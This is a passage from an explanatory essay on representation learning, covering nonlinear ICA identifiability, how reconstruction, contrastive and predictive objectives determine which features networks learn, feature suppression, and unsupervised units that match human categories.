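where λᵢ(τ) controls how variable source i is in segment τ, and q is a fixed function such as the negative square. The unknown mixing function does not appear on the right because it distorts the density equally in every segment, so its effect cancels. What remains is a linear mixture of the q(sᵢ), which linear ICA can separate.

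The proof requires independent sources, a smooth and invertible mixture, and variances that change in sufficiently different ways. It also assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to learn the perfect classifier.

The method also selects among the factors. A source with the same distribution in every segment contributes nothing to the sum, so the network is not trained to represent it. Hyvärinen and Morioka consider this useful for reducing the number of features, since a network with fewer outputs can recover just the sources that change. But a factor can be very important even if its variability does not change over time.

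In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues replaced time segments with any additional observed variable, u, such as the time, the previous frame or a class label. They showed that a variational autoencoder with a single fixed distribution over its latent variables is never identifiable. They then let the distribution depend on u and assumed that the factors are independent once u is known. If u changes the distribution in enough ways, the factors become identifiable up to simple transformations, because a false description would have to reproduce the right distribution for every value of u.

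As *I Don't Need u* (2021) notes, this guarantee holds only with infinite data, an infinitely flexible model and training that finds the global optimum. The learning is also less "unsupervised" when u is a class label.

Pairs of examples that share some factors also provide information. Locatello's thesis proposes a setting with such pairs in which the factors are identifiable even though nobody records their values. Two pictures of squares might have the same size but different brightness. Only one number differs between the pictures if they are described by z₁ and z₂, but both numbers differ if they are described by a and b. A learner that favours descriptions in which few numbers change would therefore prefer brightness and size. However, whoever collects the pairs decides what they have in common. A theorem about content and style, discussed in the next section, makes the consequences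 precise.

### Identifiability in language models

Recent work has extended these results to language models, which learn from text by predicting the next word. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work tended to combine. A model is statistically identifiable if training it again gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the true latent factors. The first property doesn't guarantee the second, because two training runs could produce the same entangled representation.

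Nelson and colleagues build on an earlier theorem about the layer just before a language model's output. With infinite data and perfect training, this layer is the same in every run except for an unknown linear transformation. They prove an approximate version for earlier layers, provided that the rest of the network does not stretch or compress distances much.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) goes further and connects the representation to concepts. It assumes that hidden concepts, with any causal relations among them, generate both a passage and its next word. Under some further conditions, the model's representation is approximately a linear transformation of the log probabilities of those concepts given the passage. This would help explain why linear probes work so well on language models. However, a rotation by 45 degrees is also a linear transformation, so the result leaves open the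 same question as the squares. A probe can find the right direction for a concept, but only with labels.

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that predict their own future representations. If the prediction is Gaussian and covers the whole latent space, the representation recovers the true factors up to a linear transformation and a shift.

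Separating the individual concepts requires stronger assumptions. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) assumes that each concept influences only a few others, at the same moment or over time. Each concept can then be identified, but not its order or scale. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) assumes a hierarchy of concepts in which no two have exactly the same causes and effects. It recovers each concept, but not the names of its values.

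It is hard to know whether real text meets these conditions, and the guarantees may be fragile even if it does. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models that make almost the same predictions from highly dissimilar representations. If their predictions had agreed exactly, their representations would have been the same up to a linear transformation. Real training achieves only near agreement, which does not guarantee this similarity.

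*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) shows that leaving the distribution of the latent variables unspecified removes exact identifiability for almost all parameter values in the models it studies. Fixing the mean, variance and any finite number of further moments does not restore it. Even the number of latent variables can be ambiguous.

### Structure in real data

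Locatello and colleagues accept the objection to their impossibility theorem that real data are not arbitrary. They write that real generative processes may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit, and that the theorem "does not necessarily mean it is an impossible endeavour in practice".

Nelson and colleagues, who include Locatello, provide some of the best evidence for this reply. They trained ordinary autoencoders on four sets of images and applied linear ICA to the codes. Averaged over the four sets, the score for how far each number in a code encoded only one true factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65. A β-VAE, which is designed for disentanglement, scored 0.59. But they used the true factors to choose the best training settings, so these are best-case figures, and the problem of choosing a model without labels remains unsolved.

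Their theory assumes that the true factors are independent and not normally distributed, and that equal changes in the factors produce roughly equal changes in the image. A white square sliding across a black background fits the last assumption well, because small steps of equal length change the same number of pixels. Nelson and colleagues concede that the corresponding condition is difficult to test in real systems.

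I think the reply successfully answers the claim that the theorem rules out disentanglement in practice. It is less helpful to someone who has only unlabelled data, because the true description and the entangled one fit the data equally well. To be confident that the learner has found the true one, they need to know something about how the data arose or check the result against labels.

### True factors and relevant factors

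Even if a learner recovered every true factor, it would still lack a way to pick out the ones that matter, as Nelson and colleagues' work on cell images shows. Biologists edit a gene in some cells, photograph them and look for differences. The pictures also vary with the microscope, the laboratory and the particular experiment. Biologists call these variations batch effects.

Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the representation of a large autoencoder trained on images of cells. They then trained a classifier to distinguish edited cells from unedited ones and tested it on plates of cells it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the score rose from 0.663 to 0.705, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rescaling the representation before applying ICA produced most of this gain, raising the score to 0.690 on its own, but ICA improved the results for all six genes they tested.

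Separating the factors was useful here, but batch effects are true factors too, since the microscope affected the image just as the gene did. The classifier learned which components to use only because its training images were labelled by which cells had been edited. A technician looking for a faulty microscope would need the components that the biologist ignores.

ICA cannot rank the factors either, because it leaves their order and size undetermined. The size is undetermined because doubling a source and halving its weights produces the same recordings. ICA can recover both voices at the party, but the listener still has to decide which one to follow.

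## How the training objective decides what is learned

Most networks that learn from unlabelled data are trained to lower a loss, not to recover the true factors. Training keeps the features that lower the loss. Every loss therefore ranks the regularities in the data, whether or not its designers intended it to. A loss for rebuilding photographs ranks them differently from a loss for matching two versions of the same photograph, and neither ranking necessarily agrees with what the network's users care about.

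### Reconstruction keeps what varies most

Suppose a factory photographs metal parts and computes two readings from each photograph. The first is overall brightness, which depends on the lighting, is unrelated to the part's quality, and has a standard deviation of 10. The second is a defect reading, which is +1 for a cracked part and −1 for a sound one, plus measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Half the parts are cracked.

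An autoencoder has to compress the two readings into one number and rebuild both from it. If its encoder and decoder are linear, the best it can do is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Brightness has a variance of 10² = 100, and the defect reading has a variance of 1² + 0.2² = 1.04. The two are unrelated, so the first principal component is brightness alone, which accounts for 100/101.04, or about 99%, of the total variance.

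A code that keeps only brightness reconstructs the data with an average squared error of 1.04, compared with 100 for a code that keeps only the defect reading. But an inspector who sorts the parts by brightness can only guess which are cracked, because cracked and sound parts are equally bright. With the discarded defect reading, the inspector could have sorted them almost perfectly, because noise gives a reading the wrong sign only about three times in ten million.

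Multiplying every defect reading by 20, as a change of units might, raises the variance of the readings to 400 × 1.04 = 416. The defect reading becomes the first component, with 81% of the variance, although the readings contain the same information as before. Any multiplier above 9.8 would have reversed the order of the components.

Statisticians often divide each reading by its standard deviation so that the result doesn't depend on the units. But then both readings have a variance of 1, and PCA can't rank either of them, or any mixture of the two, above the others, as with the round cloud of brightness and size. Watanabe showed that a learner must have unequal weights, and without this scaling the units supply them. For photographs the units are pixel intensities, which give more weight to large areas and strong contrasts, such as the brick walls in Doom.

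### Features for rebuilding and features for recognising

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the directions that hold most of the pixel variance in real photographs are also the most useful for recognising what the photographs show. They applied PCA to TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and ranked the directions by variance. A classifier trained with labels on images that kept only the top directions, which held 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy. One trained on only the bottom directions, which held 20% of the variance, reached 55%. (The two sets overlap slightly, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) The information that a small autoencoder would discard first was therefore more useful for recognition than the information it would keep.

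A large autoencoder can eventually learn both parts, but it learns the top directions first and the others exponentially more slowly. This may explain why some autoencoders keep getting better at recognition long after their reconstructions look good.

A low reconstruction error does not show which features a network has learned. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders that were identical except that one also received a classification signal. On images from ten classes, networks with the same reconstruction error ranged from about 50% to almost 90% in classification accuracy. The features useful for classification account for so little of the pixel error that learning them barely changes it.

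The mismatch depends on the data. For images without backgrounds, such as handwritten digits, a code one-fifth the size of the image worked well for both purposes. The digit is almost the only thing that varies in these images, so variance happens to be a good guide to relevance. The mismatch grew with cluttered backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution.

### Hiding part of the image

A common remedy is to disturb the input and train the network to rebuild the original, but whether this helps depends on the kind of disturbance. If an engineer adds random noise of variance s² to both of the factory's readings, keeping a reading of variance v reduces the error by v²/(v + s²). This rises with v, so the network keeps brightness, the reading with more variance, at every noise level. Balestriero and LeCun prove more generally that, for linear autoencoders, adding Gaussian noise equally in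 every direction makes the representation neither better nor worse for any later task.

A masked autoencoder divides an image into small square patches, hides most of them (typically 75%) and rebuilds the hidden ones from the rest. The network cannot copy the hidden patches, so it benefits from features that connect distant parts of the image, such as what kind of animal a visible ear and paw belong to. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from about 50% to 74%.

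But researchers have to choose the mask, and the best size differed between the data sets that Balestriero and LeCun examined. On handwritten Arabic digits, every mask larger than a single pixel made results worse. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, found that hiding two-by-two blocks of patches instead of single patches raised ImageNet accuracy by 19 percentage points. They explain that a network can fill in a single missing patch by copying from its neighbours. Eight-by-eight blocks gave poor results because their contents became unpredictable. Both groups needed labelled tasks to find out which mask was better.

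Masking also affects which features the encoder learns. A crack small enough to fit inside one patch does not help to predict the surrounding metal, so a loss that scores only the hidden patches does not train the encoder to represent such a crack in a visible patch.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless defend pixels as the least biased target. They argue that with pixels, people choose which images to capture, but "not what features to emphasize or what invariances to enforce." The choice of images can still matter a great deal, as their own training data illustrate. Product photographs and pages of text dominated the two billion images they collected from the web. To give these less emphasis, they sampled fewer of the images that were easy to reconstruct and removed those with little variety of colour. This reduced the model's error in estimating depth in indoor scenes from 0.351 to 0.321.

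Another model of the same design trained on the much smaller ImageNet collection and saw the same total number of images. It classified ImageNet photographs far better than the model trained on the selected web images (77.2% against 59.5%), but it was worse at estimating depth, with an error of 0.395. Both models had the same training objective, so these differences came from the choice of photographs.

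### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder by comparing images instead of reconstructing them. SimCLR, a standard method, makes two altered copies of each photograph, called views, by cropping it at random and distorting its colours. These alterations are called augmentations. The encoder turns each view into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for two views of the same photograph similar to each other and different from the lists for other photographs.

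The usual loss is InfoNCE:

L = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here f is the encoder, x and x⁺ are two views of the same photograph, and each xᵢ⁻ is a view of another photograph, called a negative. The dot product measures similarity, and the fraction is the probability of picking x⁺, rather than a negative, as the match for x. The temperature τ controls how much the loss concentrates on the negatives that most resemble x. If τ is 0.1, and x has a similarity of 0.9 to x⁺ and 0.1 to each of 100 negatives, the probability of picking x⁺ is 97%.

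A feature lowers this loss if it stays the same between the two views and differs between photographs. The designer therefore specifies what to ignore by choosing the augmentations. If the program distorts colours at random, colour is a poor way to match the two views, so keeping it does little to lower the loss. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the reverse of labelling, since the designer does not say what is informative but "knows what is uninformative and should be disregarded."

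Reconstruction and joint-embedding methods can learn different features from the same data. Joint-embedding methods include contrastive learning and some methods that don't use negative pairs. In the factory example, suppose the augmentation adds random brightness with standard deviation s and leaves the defect reading unchanged. A simple joint-embedding objective penalises differences between the codes for the two views and requires the code to have a variance of 1, which prevents it from collapsing to a constant. The defect reading is identical in both views and brightness is not, so the method learns the defect reading for any s above zero.

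An autoencoder that reconstructs the original readings from the altered ones still reduces its expected squared error by 100²/(100 + s²) if it keeps brightness, where s is the standard deviation of the added noise, against 1.04 if it keeps the defect reading. It switches to the defect reading only when s exceeds about 98, almost ten times the natural standard deviation of brightness. A joint-embedding method therefore needs the designer only to identify the nuisance, whereas reconstruction needs enough added noise to make brightness less useful than the defect reading.

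The designer has to identify the right nuisance. If the augmentation disturbed the defect reading and left brightness alone, the same objective would keep brightness. Van Assel and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a supervised learner with enough labelled examples can overcome badly chosen augmentations, but a self-supervised learner needs augmentations that match the nuisance closely enough, even with infinite data. The supervised learner can learn from the labels that brightness varies among parts of the same class, while the self-supervised learner can get that information only from the augmentation.

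Van Assel and colleagues' experiments with deep networks fit their theory. They corrupted ImageNet photographs with pixelation, noise or blur and measured how much accuracy fell between the mildest and most severe corruption. A masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, while two joint-embedding methods, DINO and BYOL, lost 10.5% and 12.4%. According to the theory, however, reconstruction is preferable when the nuisance is weak, because it then depends less on well-chosen augmentations. When the strength of the nuisance is unknown, they consider joint embedding more reliable, since a strong nuisance does more damage than a weak one.

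### The theorem on content and style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved what such a learner recovers under ideal conditions. In their model, an image is x = f(c, s). The content, c, consists of the factors that augmentation never changes, and the style, s, consists of those it may change, so the second view is x̃ = f(c, s̃). The theorem assumes that:

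- f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an image determines its factors.
- The factors have a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing, alone or with others, and can move to any nearby value.

The encoder g produces one number between 0 and 1 for each content factor. It minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term penalises differences between the views. H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over their whole range, so the second term prevents the encoder from giving every image the same output. InfoNCE approaches an objective of this kind as the number of negatives grows. The theorem is that any smooth encoder that minimises the objective satisfies g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h, so the encoder's output contains all the content and none of the style.

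The proof has three steps:

1. One possible encoder reads off the content and converts it to percentiles, as in Darmois's construction, so that its outputs are uniform. It gives both views the same output and has the highest possible entropy. No encoder can do better, so every minimiser must achieve both.
2. Suppose a minimiser's output depended on a style factor for some range of images. Augmentation sometimes changes that factor, so the two views would sometimes get different outputs, which contradicts step 1.
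3. The output therefore depends on content alone. Because it fills the whole space evenly, the encoder cannot have merged different values of the content.

Unlike basic ICA theory, this result allows the factors to depend on one another. However, its guarantee is weaker, because h can mix the content factors, so the learner recovers them as a block rather than individually.

"Content" is used here only as a technical term for whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, and "style" is whatever they change, so the person who writes the augmentations decides which is which. If a program rotates handwritten digits by up to 180 degrees, the difference between a 6 and a 9 becomes style, and a perfect learner discards it.

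To see what common augmentations discard, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes containing one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a cow, and trained a SimCLR-style encoder on them. They then tried to predict the known factors from its output. In these results, the score for the type of object is the accuracy of a linear classifier, and the others are R² values:

| Augmentation | Type of object | Object's position | Background colour |
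|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.99 |

Colour distortion removed the background colour and small crops removed the position, much as the theorem would suggest. The result for object type is harder to explain. Neither augmentation changes the type, so it is content under both. Yet with small crops alone, the classifier's accuracy on type was 0.14, which is chance level for seven objects. The type was fully recoverable only when the two augmentations were combined.

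### Feature suppression

When cropping is the only change made to the training images, the background colour is probably enough to match the views. This is feature suppression, in which a model fails to learn one feature because an easier one already satisfies the objective. Chen, Luo and Li studied it in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) by building images in which they controlled the competing features.

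In one experiment, SimCLR was trained on ImageNet photographs with a handwritten digit copied onto nine fixed places in each. As the number of different digit images in the training set increased, the network's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. A network trained with ImageNet labels became hardly any worse at recognising the objects, because a digit does not help to predict whether a photograph shows a dog.

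In one experiment, each image contained two digits, one fixed at 20 by 20 pixels and the other made progressively larger. When both were the same size, a linear classifier on SimCLR's features recognised the small digit 98.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 87.5% when the other digit was 50 by 50 pixels and to 24.9% at 60 by 60, compared with about 17% for an untrained network. The larger digit remained recognisable about 99% of the time. Lowering the temperature delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. When the network was trained with labels, accuracy on the small digit never dropped below 99%.

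The most extreme test added random bits to each image as extra colour channels, which augmentation left unchanged. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning useful features of the picture. Ten bits can take 1,024 values, so in a batch of 1,024 images, an encoder that reads only the bits can narrow the search for an image's other augmented view to about two photographs. Chen and colleagues found that compensating for each additional bit would require multiplying the batch size by a constant factor, which soon becomes impossible.

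The same bits hardly affected a variational autoencoder. Storing the bits did not help the autoencoder rebuild the digit, so it still had to represent the digit. A reconstruction loss favours large features over small ones, but it keeps rewarding new features even after the network can tell the images apart.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that an encoder can suppress features even when it is trained well. They consider independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. An encoder that outputs only colour, for example, gives both views the same output and fills the sphere evenly, so it reaches the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. An encoder that outputs only shape reaches the same loss, so minimising the loss does not determine which of the two features is learned.

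This seems to contradict von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem on content and style, under which a perfect learner recovers all the content. But their encoder has exactly one output for each content factor, so it can fill the output space only by using all the factors. In Robinson and colleagues' setting, a single feature can fill the space. For real photographs, nobody knows how many content factors there are, and the number of outputs is another setting the designer picks.

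Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 encoders on images that combined ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with lower loss tended to recognise colour better but shape and texture worse, so choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would often mean choosing one that was poor at shapes. Making the matching task harder, with either a lower temperature or negatives that more closely resembled x, improved recognition of shape and texture but worsened recognition of colour.

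*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* proves that if all the examples in a comparison share a feature, an encoder that minimises the loss on those comparisons suppresses that feature, because it cannot help to tell the examples apart. The paper proposes altering the encoded examples during training to weaken whichever features the encoder currently relies on, and training on both the altered and the unaltered versions. It reports less suppression and better results on photographs and medical images. The method encourages the encoder to learn a wider range of features, but has no information about which of them a later user will need.

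### Blood vessels and brain areas

Suppression also affects scientific data. In *CytoNet*, Schiffer, Boztoprak and colleagues (2025) trained networks on microscope images of thin slices of human brain. Anatomists divide the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into areas by how its cells are arranged. The researchers wanted features that distinguish these areas without having experts label a million images.

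SimCLR, tested for comparison, did poorly, often worse than a network with no pretraining. Its features grouped images more by the shape of the tissue and the pattern of blood vessels than by cortical area. The paper attributes this to ordinary augmentations, because blurring a slice or changing its contrast leaves the vessels and folds recognisable. Stronger distortions might remove those cues, but could also destroy the arrangement of cells that defines an area.

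Their alternative uses location to define similarity. CytoNet's loss resembles InfoNCE, but each pair of images i and j has a weight

ω = exp(−‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where pᵢ and pⱼ are their positions in a common map of the brain and σ is 10 millimetres. Images 10 millimetres apart have a weight of 0.61, and images 30 millimetres apart have a weight of 0.01. The network never receives the positions as input, so it has to find features of the tissue that vary smoothly across the cortex. Two neighbouring slices rarely share the same vessels, but they often share the same arrangement of cells.

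CytoNet's features gave much better results. On a test with 113 areas, its strongest version scored 0.72 out of 1 for brains that supplied training data. For brains outside the training data, the best versions scored 0.32, against 0.12 for the best general-purpose or pathology model. The network also separated the motor and sensory areas on either side of a deep groove, although they are close together and the loss favours similar features for nearby tissue.

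Anatomical knowledge replaced the image augmentations as the main source of guidance. The researchers assumed that nearby tissue is usually similar and chose the distance, σ, over which this should hold. They acknowledge that a larger σ could blur sharp boundaries. Anatomists still had to decide how many areas there are, because five standard criteria for choosing the number of clusters gave no consistent answer across regions and brains.

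### Emotion in recorded speech

The designer also influences what a contrastive learner learns by choosing the examples it has to tell apart. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) studied a model that matches sound recordings to written captions. The loss works the same way as in unsupervised contrastive learning, although the captions provide human supervision.

Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the model's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but its accuracy at recognising emotion in a voice fell from 34.8% to 21.1%. To correct this, Tonmoy collected 29,428 recordings whose captions mention emotion, but further training on them did not change the model's accuracy at recognising emotion.

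A much smaller collection did work, with 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in six emotional tones. Brief training on it raised the model's emotion accuracy to 50.8% and lowered its keyword accuracy by about five points. Because the words varied so little, they were little help in matching a recording to its caption, and the model had to use the tone of voice. In the larger collection, a caption might mention a man yelling and ducks nearby, and the model could find the right recording from the sound of the ducks without using the man's tone of voice.

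Tonmoy tested this explanation on the larger collection without changing its audio. Grouping similar scenes into the same batch did not help, because the captions still differed in small ways that the model could use. Replacing the 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the emotional tone raised accuracy from 22.1% to 31.0%, averaged over three runs. Keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%.

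The new captions are nearly emotion labels, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn emotion without such labels. But the original captions also named emotions, and they had no effect until the other differences were removed. The evidence also comes mostly from acted speech, and on improvised conversations the same change raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model can be trained on a lot of emotional speech and still not represent emotion if something else already distinguishes the recordings.

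### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Another family of methods predicts hidden parts of an image without reconstructing their pixels. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as predicting the representation of a target region from that of its surroundings. One encoder processes the visible part of the image. A second encoder, usually a slowly updated copy of the first, produces the target representation, and a small predictor network is trained to predict that representation from the first encoder's output.

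A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a learned representation of the target, so it does not need to account for every pixel. The exact position of each leaf on a tree is nearly impossible to predict, and an autoencoder is penalized for every leaf it misplaces. Training a JEPA can remove the leaves' positions from the target representation, so they no longer add to the error. The features that remain are those that the surroundings help to predict.

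How predictable something is does not determine how relevant it is. A model can easily predict part of a brick wall from the surrounding bricks, but not the more relevant monster that steps out from behind it. The 2026 identifiability result for this kind of model does not show which factors are relevant either, because it does not rank the factors that the representation recovers.

When the target can change, both encoders can give every image the same output, which makes prediction perfect but the representation useless. Designers have to prevent this collapse, and how they do it influences what the network learns.

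DINOv2, a widely used predecessor of DINOv3, has a teacher network and a student network that see different views of an image. The teacher assigns its view to a set of learned prototypes, which act as categories without names, and the student predicts the assignment. The loss is

L = −Σ q(u)ᵀ log p(v),

where q(u) is the teacher's assignment for view u, p(v) is the student's prediction from view v, and the sum runs over pairs of different views. To prevent collapse, the method balances the assignments so that all prototypes receive similar use. With 1,000 images and 100 prototypes, each prototype has to account for about ten images. If only two of the images show an ambulance, a prototype for ambulances would have to take in other things too. Balancing therefore favours categories that are about equally common, which many useful categories are not.

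DINOv2 also makes the student predict the teacher's output for hidden patches. DINOv3 keeps this combination and adds a technique called Gram anchoring. According to *DIME* (2026), a study of face images, this was introduced to prevent long training from degrading the features that describe individual parts of an image. The original loss did not penalize this degradation, so people who wanted to outline objects or estimate depth changed the objective.

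Yang and colleagues compared DINOv3 with Pixio, their own improved masked autoencoder, so their choice of tests may favour pixel reconstruction. With the encoders frozen, Pixio estimated indoor depth with less error (0.268 against 0.320) and scored higher on average on robot-control tasks (78.4 against 75.3). The two did about equally well at dividing a scene into labelled regions. DINOv3 was better at classifying ImageNet photographs with a linear probe.

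The objectives may account for part of this pattern. Cropping and enlarging a photograph changes the apparent size of things, which is a clue to their distance, so training that matches different crops rewards the encoder less for keeping that clue. But the training data also differed. Yang and colleagues point out that DINOv3's developers searched for training images similar to those in standard tests, and repeated ImageNet photographs until they made up about 10% of the training data. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison how much of DINOv3's performance comes from predicting representations and how much comes from people choosing photographs like those in the test.

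### Predicting the next word

Language models need neither augmentations nor a second encoder. Their loss for one word, or piece of a word, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Training minimises the average loss over all the words. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that prediction suits text better than images partly because text has a finite vocabulary, so a model can give a probability to every possible continuation.

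This average ranks features by how much they reduce the loss, much as pixel error does. In a contract of 1,000 words, recognising the legal style might save a model a tenth of a bit per word, or 100 bits in total. Correctly predicting whether a crucial clause contains the word "not" saves one bit if both versions were equally likely, yet the person signing the contract cares far more about that clause than about the style. A large model can learn both, just as a large autoencoder can learn fine detail as well as broad patches of colour, but the loss pushes it much more strongly towards the style.

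Prediction rewards many features that people care about. Being able to add helps a model predict the result of a sum, and keeping track of what a character knows helps it predict what the character will say. But the identifiability theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am* treats all the concepts behind a text alike, and does not establish which of them a model with limited capacity would learn first.

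Text also differs from photographs in that a writer has already chosen what to include. A photograph of an accident records the brickwork behind it, which a witness's written account would probably omit. Yang and colleagues regard this selection as a weakness of training image models on captions, because people tend to mention objects and their attributes and leave out subtle lighting and complicated spatial arrangements. For language models, it is probably a large part of why such a simple objective works so well. The model learns from what millions of writers thought worth saying, which helps greatly when their purposes resemble the user's. But it has much less to learn from when everyone in a trade takes a fact for granted and so seldom writes it down.

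## Unsupervised features that match human categories

Networks trained without labels have repeatedly learned features that people recognise, although their training objectives did not specify these features. This line of work began in 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model called sparse coding on small patches of nature photographs. The model rebuilds each patch as a weighted sum of patterns from a learned dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that is lowest when most of the weights are close to zero. The learned patterns were short edges, each with its own position, angle and width, much like the edges that excite cells in the first visual area of the brain.

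The penalty was essential to this result. PCA also finds patterns for rebuilding patches, but they spread across the whole patch and look nothing like what those cells respond to. A few edges can describe most patches, so a learner limited to a few patterns at a time finds edges. Olshausen and Field didn't build edges into the model, but they chose a penalty that favors them.

### Faces and cats in video frames

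In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) tried to learn features that detect whole objects rather than edges. They trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 machines. The training objective combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty on groups of units, which encourages the units in a group to learn similar features. The frames had no labels indicating which ones contained faces.

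The researchers tested whether any unit had learned to detect faces, using 37,000 labelled images, 13,026 of which showed a face. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face if the unit's activation was above the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no" to every image.

The network formed this unit without labels, but labels were needed to find it because nothing in the network marked it as the face unit. Picking the best-scoring of many units also inflates the result, though only slightly here, because the same search through the untrained network found a unit with 67.0% accuracy. The best of 100,000 simple filters made from pieces of the training images scored 74.0%, which is a more demanding comparison.

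The face unit depended on both the faces in the training data and the learning method. When the researchers removed the training frames in which a standard program detected a face, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. Ordinary deep autoencoders reached at most 72.3%, and K-means, a standard clustering method, reached 72.5% on shrunken images, both below the best simple filter.

Le and colleagues then looked for units that detected cat faces and human bodies, because both are common on YouTube. Using a new labelled test set for each, they found units with accuracies of about 75% for cat faces and 77% for human bodies, compared with about 68% for the best simple filters. They did not count the units that matched no category people have a name for. The experiment shows that the network had learned some human categories, but it does not show whether these were typical of its features or rare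 exceptions.

The paper also reports raising accuracy in recognising 22,000 kinds of object in ImageNet from a previous best of 9.3% to 15.8%. The final training used labels. The same network reached 13.6% without prior unsupervised training, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from something other than the unlabelled images.

### Sentiment in product reviews

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a more precise match in text. They trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then used labelled reviews to fit a simple classifier to the network's activations, and noticed that its predictions depended mostly on one unit. On film reviews, a threshold on that unit alone separated positive from negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096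 units together.

The unit also affected the text that the network generated. Fixing it at a positive value produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and fixing it at a negative value produced complaints. This is better evidence that the network uses the unit than a probe can give, because a probe can detect information that the network contains but never uses.

Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment is useful for predicting the rest of a review, since a customer who starts out angry will probably keep writing angry words. This explains why the network would represent sentiment, but not why it would use a single unit rather than spreading the information over hundreds. They suspect the network's design played a part. The network updates its memory by multiplying units one at a time, which treats individual units differently from mixtures of them. A rotated version of the representation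 would no longer work the same way, so the architecture may have supplied the kind of preference that the data alone cannot.

The choice of data also mattered. The network found sentiment without labels, but Radford and colleagues wanted a good representation of sentiment and therefore trained it on product reviews, whose main purpose is to express opinions. They considered it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. Their own network did poorly at judging whether two image captions had similar meanings. On reviews of local businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, perhaps because product reviews seldom discuss hospitality or atmosphere.

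Later models have produced unintended matches. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron et al., 2021) introduced DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2 and DINOv3. DINO divides an image into patches and computes how much attention to give each one when summarising the image. The patches that received the most attention often traced the outline of the main object. Their overlap with outlines drawn by people was 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for the same kind of network trained with labels and 22.0% for an untrained one.

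Labels probably help less than DINO's training in separating an object from its background, since a network can often recognise a boat from the water around it. DINO is trained to match different crops of one photograph, and the crops often share the main object, partly because of how photographers frame their pictures. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to find many interpretable features in language models as well.

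### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

One explanation for these matches is that the world determines which features a good learner finds. Every good learner would then find the same features, without anyone having to choose them.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either will come to represent the real things behind them.

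To test this, they needed to compare a model that only reads text with one that only sees images. They used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, and asked whether the two models agree about which items are close together:

1. For each picture, find the ten pictures whose representations in the vision model are nearest to it.
2. For its caption, find the ten captions whose representations in the language model are nearest.
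3. Count how many of the ten items are the same in both lists, and divide by ten.
4. Average the result over all the pictures.

A score of 1 means the models agree on every neighbour. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

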